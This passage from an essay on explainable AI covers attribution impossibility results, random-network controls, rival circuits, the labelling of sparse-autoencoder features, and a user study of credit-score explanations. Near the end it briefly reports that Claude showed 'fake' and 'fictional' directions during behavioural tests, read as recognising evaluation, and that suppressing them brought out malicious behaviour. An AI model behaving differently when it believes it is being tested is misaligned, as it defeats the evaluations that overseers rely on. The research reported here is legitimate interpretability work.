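Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, argue that XAI generally lacks a ground truth, a definitive standard for checking explanations. But for some practical questions, the ground truth is easy to get. Anyone who can run the bank's model can find out whether a slightly higher income raises the applicant's score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, used such questions to test attributions, first mathematically and then on trained networks.

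Their theorem covers every attribution method that is *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the reference data (the Shapley axioms call this efficiency). Suppose a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. A method is linear, in their sense, if it gives each feature the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that some reference values lie outside the neighbourhood the reader is asking about, and that the class of possible models includes ones that combine any chosen behaviour near the applicant with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

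Suppose a reader wants to know whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output, and applies any rule she likes to the attribution alone. Take the rule's success rate on the rising model where it does worst, and its success rate on the falling model where it does worst. The theorem says that

success rate (rising) + success rate (falling) ≤ 1

A coin toss scores ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

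A model with income as its only input shows why. An applicant earns 40,000 and the baseline is 20,000. Completeness requires income's attribution to equal the model's score at 40,000 minus its score at 20,000.

| Income | Score, model A | Score, model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 (baseline) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 35,000 | 0.45 | 0.525 |
| 40,000 (applicant) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 45,000 | 0.55 | 0.475 |
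| Attribution of income | −0.10 | −0.10 |

A small pay rise helps the applicant under model A and hurts her under model B, but the attributions are identical. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features. If the other features don't affect the output, income's attribution is the same as in the one-feature model.

In both models, −0.10 is the correct difference from the baseline, but it is a mistake to infer the slope at 40,000 from it. People do make this mistake. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival.

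The theorem covers only the worst case in a class of models, and training might mostly produce models that are better behaved. Most attribution methods correctly identify the behaviour of a linear model, and the plain gradient is perfectly reliable for detecting sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result for simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. Under their conditions, the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope more than a quarter of the time, but less than half.

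To see what happens with real training, they used five tabular data sets, including one on credit approvals, and three image data sets. They trained ten networks on each and explained 20 test cases per network. For each feature they tested, they made 20 copies of the case, moved the feature up or down by up to 10% of its range, and ran the network on the copies. One task was to predict from the attribution whether raising the feature would increase the output, and the other was to predict whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better than chance on some of the tabular tasks. On images, every method was close to chance.

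Part of this failure may come from how the experiment read the attributions. In the first task, a large positive attribution counted as a prediction that raising the feature would help. But for a linear model with the link between features broken, the attribution is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the feature's mean, so anyone with a below-average income gets a negative number even if more income always helps. Dividing by xᵢ − μᵢ would recover the right answer. The results fit this explanation, because Integrated Gradients generally did worse with the average case as its baseline than with every feature at its minimum, where the difference from the baseline is never negative. For curved models, the theorem rules out any reliable correction. People who read the raw sign this way are still at fault, and Bilodeau and colleagues chose their rule to match published uses.

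They recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model many times. For ten pixels that might form a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful effect more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the model's output cannot change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features examined together. For a single feature such as income, an ICE curve already does much the same thing.

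### Blank controls

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time identified parts of the salmon's brain as "significantly" predictive of the emotional situations because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. A scan contains many small regions, and if each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, some will appear predictive by chance.

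*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, a language model, after replacing all its trained weights with random numbers, so the network has learned nothing about films. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged its activations over each sentence and looked for correlations with whether the review was positive. Several correlations were nominally significant. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted the sentiment of new sentences with better than trivial accuracy.

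A correction for multiple comparisons should remove the stray correlations, but the probe's result has a different cause. Random weights scramble the words of a sentence without erasing them, so a classifier trained on the scrambled version can still learn that some patterns go with praise, much as it could from the words themselves. The probe correctly finds that the activations contain information about sentiment. It is a mistake to infer from this that BERT computes sentiment, and people can make the same mistake with the trained version.

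Adebayo and colleagues (2018) made this control famous with heatmaps. Schuster and Boge recount that the team compared the heatmaps of trained image classifiers with those of untrained networks that had the same architecture but random weights. The two sets could look strikingly similar. A method that mostly traces edges in the photograph would produce this result, because it would return a chicken-shaped picture for any network given a photograph of a chicken. The picture would look sensible to someone who expects the classifier to attend to the chicken, but it would contain nothing about what the classifier had learned.

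The same question now arises for labelled internal features. Researchers often find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Heap and colleagues found apparently interpretable features in language models with random weights. Their paper was originally titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. Its later title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), is a more precise criticism of the automatic scores that researchers use to judge whether features are interpretable. If features from a random network can score as well as those from a trained one, a good score is not evidence that training produced the feature.

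The random-network control rules out one particular inference, that a method's output reflects something the model learned. It doesn't show that features found in trained models are illusions. Anthropic changed Claude's answer by swapping "Texas" features for "California" ones, and no score for a label's interpretability provides that kind of evidence. A random network also isn't a perfect blank, because its architecture still transforms the input, and a gradient computed on it is a correct gradient.

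*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes making such controls routine. A researcher runs the same analysis on the trained network and on, say, 20 randomised copies. If the trained network gives a stronger result than all 20, the probability of this happening by chance is 1/21, or just under 5%. The paper reports that for probes this removes some false discoveries and makes the remaining effects much smaller. Other controls are narrower. Randomising a single block of the network tests whether that block's training matters, and analysing a partly trained copy can show whether the result appears before the model performs well. Many of these controls take little compute even for large models, since they require no retraining. The paper calls passing them a low bar. A heatmap that changes when the weights change may still be wrong about the trained model.

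### Agreement between methods

When SHAP and LIME give an applicant different reasons for her rejection, the bank has a conflict that Krishna and colleagues named "the disagreement problem" in 2022. Schuster and Boge cite studies in which the two methods rarely agreed, and they propose a way to decide when agreement should count. For a case z, let X(z) be one method's explanation and X̂(z) the other's. The methods agree if

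d(X(z), φ(X̂(z))) < ε

where φ translates the second explanation into the form of the first, d measures how far apart they are, and ε is the difference that the context allows. This is only half of what they call explanatory robustness. The methods must also give different explanations for clearly different cases or models. Otherwise, two edge-tracing heatmaps would pass by agreeing about everything.

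Schuster and Boge also want to test whether each method explains similar cases similarly and different cases differently before anyone compares it with other methods. Several heatmap methods fail the first requirement, because their heatmaps changed when researchers shifted all the input data by a constant, even though the network's predictions stayed identical. An example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin shows a failure of the second, with very similar heatmaps for two radically different predictions. Schuster and Boge consider these criteria necessary for trust but accept that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness.

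However, their formal criteria have no term for independence, which Hacking's argument depends on. The electron and fluorescence microscopes share almost no physics. Schuster and Boge say that SHAP, LIME and heatmaps have different sources of error "prima facie", but SHAP and LIME both run the model on altered copies of the case and summarise the results as one number per feature.

If nobody under 25 in the bank's data has spent nine years in a job, the model has never had to score such a person, so its output for one is more or less arbitrary and might be very low. LIME could create such people when it alters an applicant's age, and SHAP could too if the analyst varies features independently. Both methods might then show youth counting heavily against applicants with long service, although the bank will never have a young applicant with long service. Their agreement would come from this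 shared step, just as two electron microscopes with the same fault could produce the same false image.

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods work differently, because they are less likely to share an error. When Olah and colleagues tested curve detectors, for example, a mistake in the image generator would not have made their hand-built copy of the detectors work.

Disagreement between explanation methods can also mislead. Schuster and Boge require that methods share an explanatory goal before anyone compares them, and SHAP and LIME often answer different questions. SHAP gives the applicant's income of 40,000 a value of −0.10 relative to approved applicants, who earn 50,000 on average. For the same linear model, LIME gives a slope of +0.01 per thousand. The signs are opposite, but dividing −0.10 by her distance from the average, −10 thousand, gives +0.01, so the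 methods agree under the right translation φ. For a curved model there may be no such translation, because the SHAP value, unlike the slope, depends on the model's behaviour far from the applicant. A bank that has to resolve the conflict should therefore first ask what the applicant wants to know. If she wants to know what a pay rise would do, rerunning the model with the higher income answers her question better than a vote among explanation methods.

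Explanations can also differ because the models do. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a limit on ranking features that are closely correlated. It starts from the "Rashomon property", which means that equally good models can rely on different features. Suppose income and spending carry nearly the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income, and another may produce one that relies mostly on spending. A ranking that always orders the two features and is faithful to each model has to change between these runs, so it cannot also be stable. The core of the proof takes four lines and was checked by computer. An auditor who retrains the model and gets a different ranking may therefore have found a real difference between two models rather than a fault in the explanation method.

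### Intervention and rival circuits

The most demanding way to test an explanation is to act on it. Researchers can do this more freely with a neural network than with a cell because they can alter any step of the network's computation. Much of this work involves looking for circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that carry out a task. To check a candidate circuit, researchers commonly switch off everything outside it and see whether the network still gives the same outputs.

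A tiny network shows how more than one circuit can pass the same test. It has one input, which is 0 or 1, and two internal units that both copy it. The output is 1 if at least one of the units is on, so either unit alone would give the same output.

| Units left working | Output when the input is 1 |
| --- | --- |
| Both | 1 |
| First only | 1 |
| Second only | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

One researcher proposes a circuit that runs through the first unit and finds that the output is still correct when the second is switched off. Another proposes a circuit through the second unit and gets equally good results with the first switched off. Both circuits match the outputs and neither can be any smaller, but they imply that different units produce the output. The network is *overdetermined*, meaning that it contains several causal routes, each sufficient by itself.

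Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched toy models exhaustively for such rivals. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, they found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, and even explanations of random networks. Many rival circuits remained after they selected for both faithfulness and minimality. Exhaustive search is practical only in very small networks, so nobody knows how many rivals a circuit in a commercial language model has. But large networks contain many redundant pathways, so there is little reason to expect fewer.

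Redundancy also makes failed interventions hard to interpret. If a researcher switches off the first unit and nothing changes, she may conclude that it plays no part, even though the second unit has compensated for it. Researchers have seen this in language models and call it the hydra effect. A successful intervention can also mislead. Changing an activation may open a pathway that the model does not normally use, so that the output changes as predicted but through a different mechanism from the one the researcher proposed.

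Interchange interventions, which copy activations from one run of a model into another, separate rival explanations better than switching parts off. To test Anthropic's account of how Claude adds 36 and 59, a researcher could copy the activations of the supposed last-digit path from a run on 36 + 52, which is 88, into the run on 36 + 59. If the account is right, the answer should change from 95 to 98. Few wrong accounts would predict that number, whereas many would predict that damaging the path makes the answer worse. However, two incompatible explanations can both pass nearly all of these tests.

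*Dead Salmons* describes the difficulty in statistical terms. A researcher chooses a set of questions about the network, a class of admissible explanations and a measure of error. Each explanation e then has an average error

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D is the measure of error. The task is *identifiable* if only one explanation has the lowest average error, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore. If several tie, collecting more data on the same questions won't separate them. The researcher should then report all of them, or ask different questions. She cannot solve the problem by asking fewer, because removing a question never rules out an explanation that already fitted perfectly.

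A realist can reply that the network still runs one particular algorithm, whatever researchers can prove about it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue along these lines for a single ur-explanation. Rival circuits don't refute their argument, but they do show that passing the usual tests doesn't establish that an explanation is the ur-explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also developed criteria, such as simplicity, for choosing among explanations that fit equally well. These often help, but in the two-unit network the rivals are mirror images, so neither is simpler.

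Another reply is that both researchers ran too few tests. Each tested what happens without the other's unit but not without her own. Together, the four rows of the table contradict the claim that the first unit is needed and the claim that the second is needed, and they fit the explanation that either unit is enough. But the network's behaviour can be evidence for that explanation over the others only after someone thinks of switching off both units and allows "either one" as a possible answer.

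## Naming what an explanation has found

An explanation can pass tests like these and still mean nothing to its reader. Someone has to decide that the highlighted pixels show a dog's ear, or that a unit represents deception, before anyone can draw a conclusion about ears or deception.

In *What do algorithms explain?*, Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) argue that an explanation method can produce something meaningful only in terms people already understand. They distinguish technical attributes, which exist only for computation, from interpreted attributes, which people can understand and discuss in at least some context. In the bank's data, "debts" is interpreted and "component 7" is technical. In their view, XAI methods address only the question of how to represent a model as a simple function of interpreted attributes. This requires approximation, which replaces the model with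 something simpler, and translation, which replaces technical attributes with interpreted ones. SHAP and LIME approximate the model but don't translate its attributes.

Their example is a spam filter. If the filter receives a single bit that is 1 only when an email contains the word "money", that input is easy to translate into words. If it receives a number computed by compressing the whole email, someone may discover that the number tends to be high when "money" appears. But if the number matches no word or idea that people have, no translation exists. What an input means also depends on the reader, since a sender's IP address means something to a system administrator but little to most people who receive email.

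People usually label the parts inside a neural network based on a correlation like the one with "money". Such a label easily goes beyond the evidence. The number might also be high for "cash" or "invoice", and nobody will notice unless they look at emails containing those words.

### Saying what a region depicts

Image models receive pixels, and a single pixel is a technical attribute for nearly everyone. When a heatmap of a dog photograph is highest at the top of the head, the viewer recognises the ear from her own knowledge of dogs. But the same pixels also show brown fur, a pointed outline and a patch of shadow, and the classifier may depend on any of these. Some methods automate the naming by comparing a network's activations with a database of images in which people have marked objects, shapes and colours. Renftle and colleagues call the need for such a database the main limitation of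 these methods. If a network responds to something nobody marked, the closest available label will be wrong.

Most people can recognise a dog's ear, but naming part of a painting can take historical knowledge. Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, studied CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. Seven heatmap methods showed which parts of a painting contributed to the score for a term such as "snake". Thirty-three participants, most with basic knowledge of art history, marked the relevant region and then ranked the heatmaps by how well they matched that region. Schneider measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

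| Term | Painting | Agreement (W) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flower | Monet, *Japanese Footbridge* | 0.83 |
| Snake | von Stuck, *Adam and Eve* | 0.71 |
| Left foot | Ingres, *Oedipus and the Sphinx* | 0.62 |
| Virgin Mary | Botticelli, *The Lamentation* | 0.52 |
| Sphinx | Ingres, *Oedipus and the Sphinx* | 0.28 |
| Lustful | van der Helst, *The Musician* | 0.13 |

People agreed most about concrete objects with clear edges and least about "lustful", which has no edges. But agreement doesn't show that they identified the right thing. In Botticelli's painting, the dead Christ lies in the Virgin's lap while two other women support his head and feet. Participants often marked these women as the Virgin too, although they are Mary Magdalene and, very probably, Mary of Clopas. The Ingres contains three left feet, including one in shadow and one severed at the bottom of the canvas. Participants seem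 to have marked only the obvious one.

Petrus Christus's painting of a goldsmith's shop shows a red wedding girdle hanging over the ledge. Participants who were asked to mark the "girdle" chose the belt on the woman's hips far more often than the one on the ledge. If a heatmap had highlighted the strip of red on the ledge, many of them would probably have thought the heatmap was wrong.

The heatmaps for "thief" were also poor. Antonello da Messina's *Calvary* shows two men crucified beside Christ, whom only a viewer who knows the story can identify as thieves. Two methods weakly highlighted both men, and another highlighted only one man's feet. Schneider concludes that CLIP has no stable visual concept of a thief, and that no heatmap can recover what the model doesn't encode. That may be right, but poor heatmaps alone can't establish it, because the method can also be at fault. When Schneider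 tested the methods on a collection of paintings in which people had drawn boxes around objects, they located 24% to 52% of the objects acceptably, depending on the method.

### From activations to a labelled feature

Someone viewing a heatmap can look at the picture, but the interior of a language model has no comparable image, so researchers have to construct the things they name. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, which involves assumptions at every step.

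A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, a layer of the model produces a list of numbers, x, called activations. Researchers treat x as a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers in the list. A direction in this activation space is a particular combination of these numbers. The researcher chooses a layer and a collection of texts, and assumes that what she is looking for exists at that layer and occurs in those texts.

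**Objective.** *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard form:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first line turns x into a longer list of feature activations, h, and ReLU replaces any negative value with zero. The second line rebuilds x by adding up one direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's activation. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to make the loss small. The loss grows with the reconstruction error and with the sum of the feature activations, and λ sets how much weight the sum gets relative to the error.

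This penalty helps determine what counts as one feature. Suppose the activations have two dimensions, one for how Spanish a text is and one for how legal it is, and a Spanish contract gives x = (3, 4). An autoencoder with one feature for each dimension rebuilds x exactly with activations of 3 and 4. An autoencoder with a single feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) also rebuilds x exactly, with an activation of 5. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the two features and 0.5 for the single one. Training will therefore favour a feature for "Spanish legal text" over separate features for "Spanish" and "legal", provided Spanish contracts are common enough in the data.

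Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the sparse autoencoder as their example of theory-ladenness. A researcher who uses one commits to the theory that features are rarely active and combine by addition. Choosing a particular architecture adds further assumptions. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps only the k largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero, so a researcher who chooses it assumes that a feature is seldom both weakly active and important. This design could discard a weakly active feature for "not" even if that feature reversed the meaning of a sentence.

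They don't think better engineering could remove these commitments, because separating concepts without labelled examples is impossible in general unless one assumes something about the structure of the data. They say one might choose an assumption because it seems to fit the data or because it makes the result easier for people to understand. The second reason concerns the reader rather than the network, which could compute in ways that are hard for people to understand.

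Each feature an autoencoder learns is a direction with a number but no name. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that autoencoders trained on identical data learn different features when their random starting points differ, so "Feature 4,012" in one may have no counterpart in another.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a typical labelling procedure. The researchers measure a feature's activation on every token of 50,000 short fragments of web text and rescale the values from 0 to 10. They show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations, with the values attached, and ask it to suggest when the feature is active. The procedure assumes that the strongest activations reveal what the feature represents, that five fragments are enough, and that a short phrase can describe it.

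If all five fragments show characters lying to each other, the label will probably be "deception". The same fragments might also fit "dialogue in crime fiction" or "someone keeps a secret". None of the fragments shows the language model deceiving anyone, but an auditor who finds the feature active in the model's own answers may take the label to mean that the model is being deceptive.

To score the label, another language model then receives it with ten new fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random, and predicts the activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This step assumes that a label is good if it helps someone predict when the feature is active.

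### How the examples can mislead

Before sparse autoencoders became common, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how much the interpretation of a neuron depends on the choice of examples. They gave BERT about 625,000 sentences from four collections and read the ten sentences in each collection that activated a neuron most. In questions from Quora, neuron 221 appeared to detect song titles, since its top sentences asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In passages from Wikipedia, its top sentences described events and began with a date. In novels, its top sentences described people taking objects out of coats, pockets and briefcases.

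Neuron 221 was not unusual, since the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Annotators examined sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were a neuron's top sentences or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons but in only 14% of the sets of randomly selected sentences, so they had not imagined most of the patterns. Directions that the researchers had picked at random produced patterns about as often as neurons did, in 82% of sets.

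The main explanation is geometrical. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and similar. Similarly, the ten northernmost houses in a city are probably in one district and look alike, but their shared style is not what "north" means, and the northernmost houses in another city will look different.

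The annotators also contributed to the illusion. One found about 0.6 patterns per direction and another 1.6, and Bolukbasi and colleagues suspect that some patterns came from an annotator's overactive imagination.

They also found directions whose meaning was consistent across all four collections. For 915 common words, they checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose through five levels. In 0.8% of neuron-word pairs, the frequency rose steadily in all four collections, and in another 0.8% it fell steadily in all four. If the five levels were in random order, the chance of a steady rise would be 1 in 120 in one collection and about 1 in 200 million in four independent ones. The words most often involved were ordinary ones such as "can", "is" and "that".

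This study covered single neurons and random directions in BERT's last layer. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find better directions, but researchers still usually label their features by looking at the examples with the highest activations. Those examples can be misleading even for a better direction, especially if they all come from one kind of text.

### What a label's score measures

Researchers now label thousands of features and rely on language models to check the labels. These checks seem fairly reliable. In *C²R* (2026), one language model wrote each label from 15 examples, and another, GPT-5-mini, used the label to predict whether the feature would be active on 15 unseen examples. GPT-5-mini's answers matched human judges' 97.3% of the time, although the correlation between them was only 0.74, which can happen when one answer is much more common than the other. Replacing GPT-5-mini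 with the larger GPT-5 gave similar scores, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.94.

The examples are a bigger problem. van der Ben and colleagues scored about 250 features in each of two language models and changed one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation,

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

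where the variance within features is how much one feature's score moves when the procedure changes. A value near 1 means that well-labelled features keep their high scores. Below 0.5, the convention is to call the scores unreliable. These are their results for Apertus-8B, the larger model:

| What changed | Predicting activations | Picking out active passages | Judging marked tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
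| Collection of texts | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

Rewording a label made little difference to the first two kinds of score, but drawing different examples from the same collection almost completely changed which features scored well. The labels stayed similar in meaning, so a researcher who compared only labels would not have noticed the change.

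The effect of changing the text collection is harder to judge. A feature that is active only on computer code should score differently on Wikipedia because of what the feature responds to. But two collections of general web text also produced top-ten lists that overlapped less than chance would predict, which specialisation can't easily explain. Average scores were steadier than individual ones. With the smaller model, the average score for picking out active passages stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four collections. A claim that a typical label is moderately good may therefore still hold when the examples change, even if a claim that one particular label is excellent does not.

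Even a stable score may have little to do with the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen (2026) examined test items on Neuronpedia, a public website for inspecting internal features. In these tests, a language model sees a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether they fit the label. Chen points out that the website cuts each positive example around the token where the feature is most active, and that in 91.3% of these examples, that token is exactly in the middle.

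The rule "answer yes if the middle token is marked" does not use the label, yet it scored 0.979 on items for 500 features, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Language models that used the labels scored 0.838. The website had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from its code, partly by inference. If the marks in the negative examples are placed at random, the rule's score falls to 0.880. But a rule that only counts the marks does not depend on those positions, and it scores 0.969.

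This doesn't prove that the language models exploited the shortcut, and they rarely followed it in the few items where it gave the wrong answer. But a model could score well on such a test without reading the labels, so Chen built passages in which the most active token could be anywhere. A commercial model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the activations of 49 features when it was given the real labels, and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled between features. The labels do carry information, but a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in activation. The random-network controls also showed that features can score well even in an untrained network.

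### Labels as hypotheses

A defender of labelled features can accept most of this and still argue that a label is a hypothesis, and that a bad procedure for proposing hypotheses does little harm if good tests follow. The claim "this gene affects eye colour" was also once a guess, and nobody objects to it for that reason.

Predicting activations is one such test, but Chen cites work by Huang and colleagues showing that a label can predict a unit's activity well and still miss what the unit does in the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from Harding three conditions for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property. The model must use that information, so that removing it makes the model worse at tasks that depend on it. The activations must also be able to misrepresent, so that replacing them with activations from another input can make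 the model treat the current input as having a property it lacks. Scores for labels provide evidence only about the first condition.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested all three on Anthropic's Claude models. Their method reverses the usual order by starting from words and looking for the directions that go with them. For each layer ℓ they calculated

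J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the activation at that layer and h_final is the activation at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a slight change in the first would change the second, and the average runs over a thousand prompts. Multiplying J_ℓ h_ℓ by the matrix that the model uses to choose its next token gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are the labels.

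By construction, therefore, a direction labeled "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the word "spider" now or later. To say that the model uses the direction to represent spiders is a further claim. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8, and "spider" is among the top labels in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed to 6. If the direction only promoted a word, the swap might have made the model write "ant", but not the number of legs on an ant.

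The "spider" direction might have contained a little of "8", in which case the swap would have inserted the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping the number directions instead, and found that the animal swap took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than the number swap. The model apparently used the animal before it computed the number.

Across 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in the smallest of the three models and 70% in the two larger ones. In another experiment, the same swap, such as France for China, had to work for several questions, including the capital, the language and the continent. The swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength.

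Failures are harder to interpret. Swapping number words seldom worked, and Gurnee and colleagues give two possible reasons. The model may handle small numbers outside the directions their method finds, or it may represent them in a way that doesn't match the directions for the words. The method also misses any concept that takes more than one token to name, and its labels are mostly noise in the first third of the network.

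Researchers dispute whether successful swaps are reliable evidence. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that swapping activations along selected directions can itself produce interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that intuitive and desirable explanations would also count as illusions under the proposed definition. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method.

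### One label, four tasks

Gurnee and colleagues ran a good test of the label "Spanish". They gave Claude eight short passages, each in a language that the text never named. For a Spanish passage, they replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one at the question's tokens and gave Claude four kinds of task.

| Task | "Spanish" readable? | After the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name the language | Yes | "French" |
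| Use the language to answer a question | Yes | "Bonjour" instead of "Hola", Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez |
| Continue the passage | Yes | Still fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Still correct |

The swap shows that Claude uses the direction to name the language and reason about it, so the direction does more than accompany Spanish text. It can also misrepresent the language. The experiment also shows that a readable label is not evidence that Claude is using the direction. Someone who saw "Spanish" while Claude was continuing the passage might conclude that the direction was keeping the text in Spanish, but replacing it did not affect the continuation.

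One possible reason is that the swap left the passage unchanged, so Claude could have picked up the language from it. A similar experiment on line lengths makes this less likely to be the full explanation. The researchers changed the directions for numbers at every token, which changed Claude's answer to a question about the length of a line but not where it broke the lines of its own text.

The test doesn't show whether "French" means the language or the nationality. "Bonjour" and Victor Hugo fit both, as does the franc, which Claude gave instead of the peseta when asked about the currency before the euro. A question with a different answer for each meaning would help, but someone has to suspect the ambiguity before writing it.

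Such questions are easy to write for languages and spiders, because everyone agrees on how to say hello in French and how many legs an ant has, but harder for the labels that matter most to safety researchers. When Gurnee and colleagues examined Claude during tests of its behaviour, they sometimes found the labels "fake" and "fictional", which they interpret as Claude recognising that it was being evaluated. Suppressing the directions with these labels could bring out malicious behaviour that had not appeared before, so the directions affect what the model does. But "fictional" could mean "this is a test of me" or "this is a made-up story", and the change in behaviour is consistent with either meaning.

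## What readers infer from an explanation

A label such as "fictional" leaves people guessing what the internal feature stands for. Nobody has to guess what a bank means by an applicant's number of loans, but a reader can still draw the wrong conclusion from its attribution. Suppose a model scores applicants on their number of loans, n, and nothing else:

score = 1 − (n − 3)² / 10

The score is highest at three loans, perhaps because people with fewer have little record of repaying and people with more struggle to keep up. If equal numbers of past applicants have one, two, three, four and five loans, their average score is 0.8.

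| Loans | Score | Attribution | Score with one more loan | Score with one loan fewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both applicants get a correct attribution of −0.2, but one should add a loan and the other should drop one, and neither can tell from the attribution which to do. If the applicant with one loan concludes that she has too many and drops it, her score falls to 0.1.

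Her mistake is an *out-of-scope inference*, a conclusion that a reader draws from an explanation that does not support it. An output's *explanatory scope* is the set of conclusions it can support by itself. The scope of her −0.2 includes "my number of loans lowered my score compared with the average" but not "I should have fewer loans". Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a class of attribution methods has this problem, but studies of people are needed to find out whether readers notice it.

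### Four questions about one refusal

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no formal training in machine learning. The participants read about Alex, who wanted a higher credit limit. He needed a score of 50 out of 100, but a neural network trained on real credit records had given him 31, based on six features including his number of loans. Participants studied a SHAP bar chart, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves, one at a time. After each, they answered four questions using only that explanation and described how they had reached their answers.

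None of the three explanations is enough to answer all four questions. The table shows how many participants inferred an answer that the explanation did not support.

| Question | SHAP | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which features had the biggest impact? | In scope | 7 | 9 |
| Did the feature's current value help or hurt? | In scope | 4 | 6 |
| What would raising the feature do? | 4 | 1 | In scope |
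| What could Alex change to score 50? | 3 | In scope | In scope |

Participants generally understood what an explanation stated, but made mistakes when they relied on plausible assumptions about how it worked. One participant concluded from the three negative SHAP contributions that "their values were low and we need to increase them". An applicant with five loans who reasoned this way would lower her score from 0.6 to 0.1.

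Seven participants assumed that the features in the counterfactual mattered most. For the applicant in the earlier example, who scored 0.42, debts contributed −0.12 and income −0.10. But software that measures distance in standard deviations would produce a counterfactual that changes her income, so a reader who made this assumption would wrongly conclude that income mattered most.

All nine inferred feature importance from the ICE curves. One chose Alex's rate of on-time payments because its curve was the steepest. A steep curve means that changing the feature would change the prediction a lot, but the feature's current value may have contributed little. In a linear model, for example, an average payment record contributes nothing, however steep its curve. All nine also assumed that Alex's curves would apply to other applicants.

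An out-of-scope inference can still be true. One participant decided that Alex's number of loans had helped him because it was at the peak of the curve. That would be right in the one-feature model above, since an applicant with three loans scores 1.0 and no reference group can average higher. But when features interact, SHAP also runs the model with other people's values for Alex's remaining features, and the best number of loans may be different with those values. The participant could not tell from the curve which case applied to Alex.

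Even the answers that Xuan and colleagues count as in scope can involve a doubtful step. To find how Alex could reach 50, participants added up the gains from several ICE curves, which works only if the features don't interact. Suppose a model gives 20 extra points to anyone who has either low credit use or a perfect payment record. For an applicant with neither, each curve shows a gain of 20, but making both changes would also add only 20 points, not 40.

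### How this compares with earlier studies

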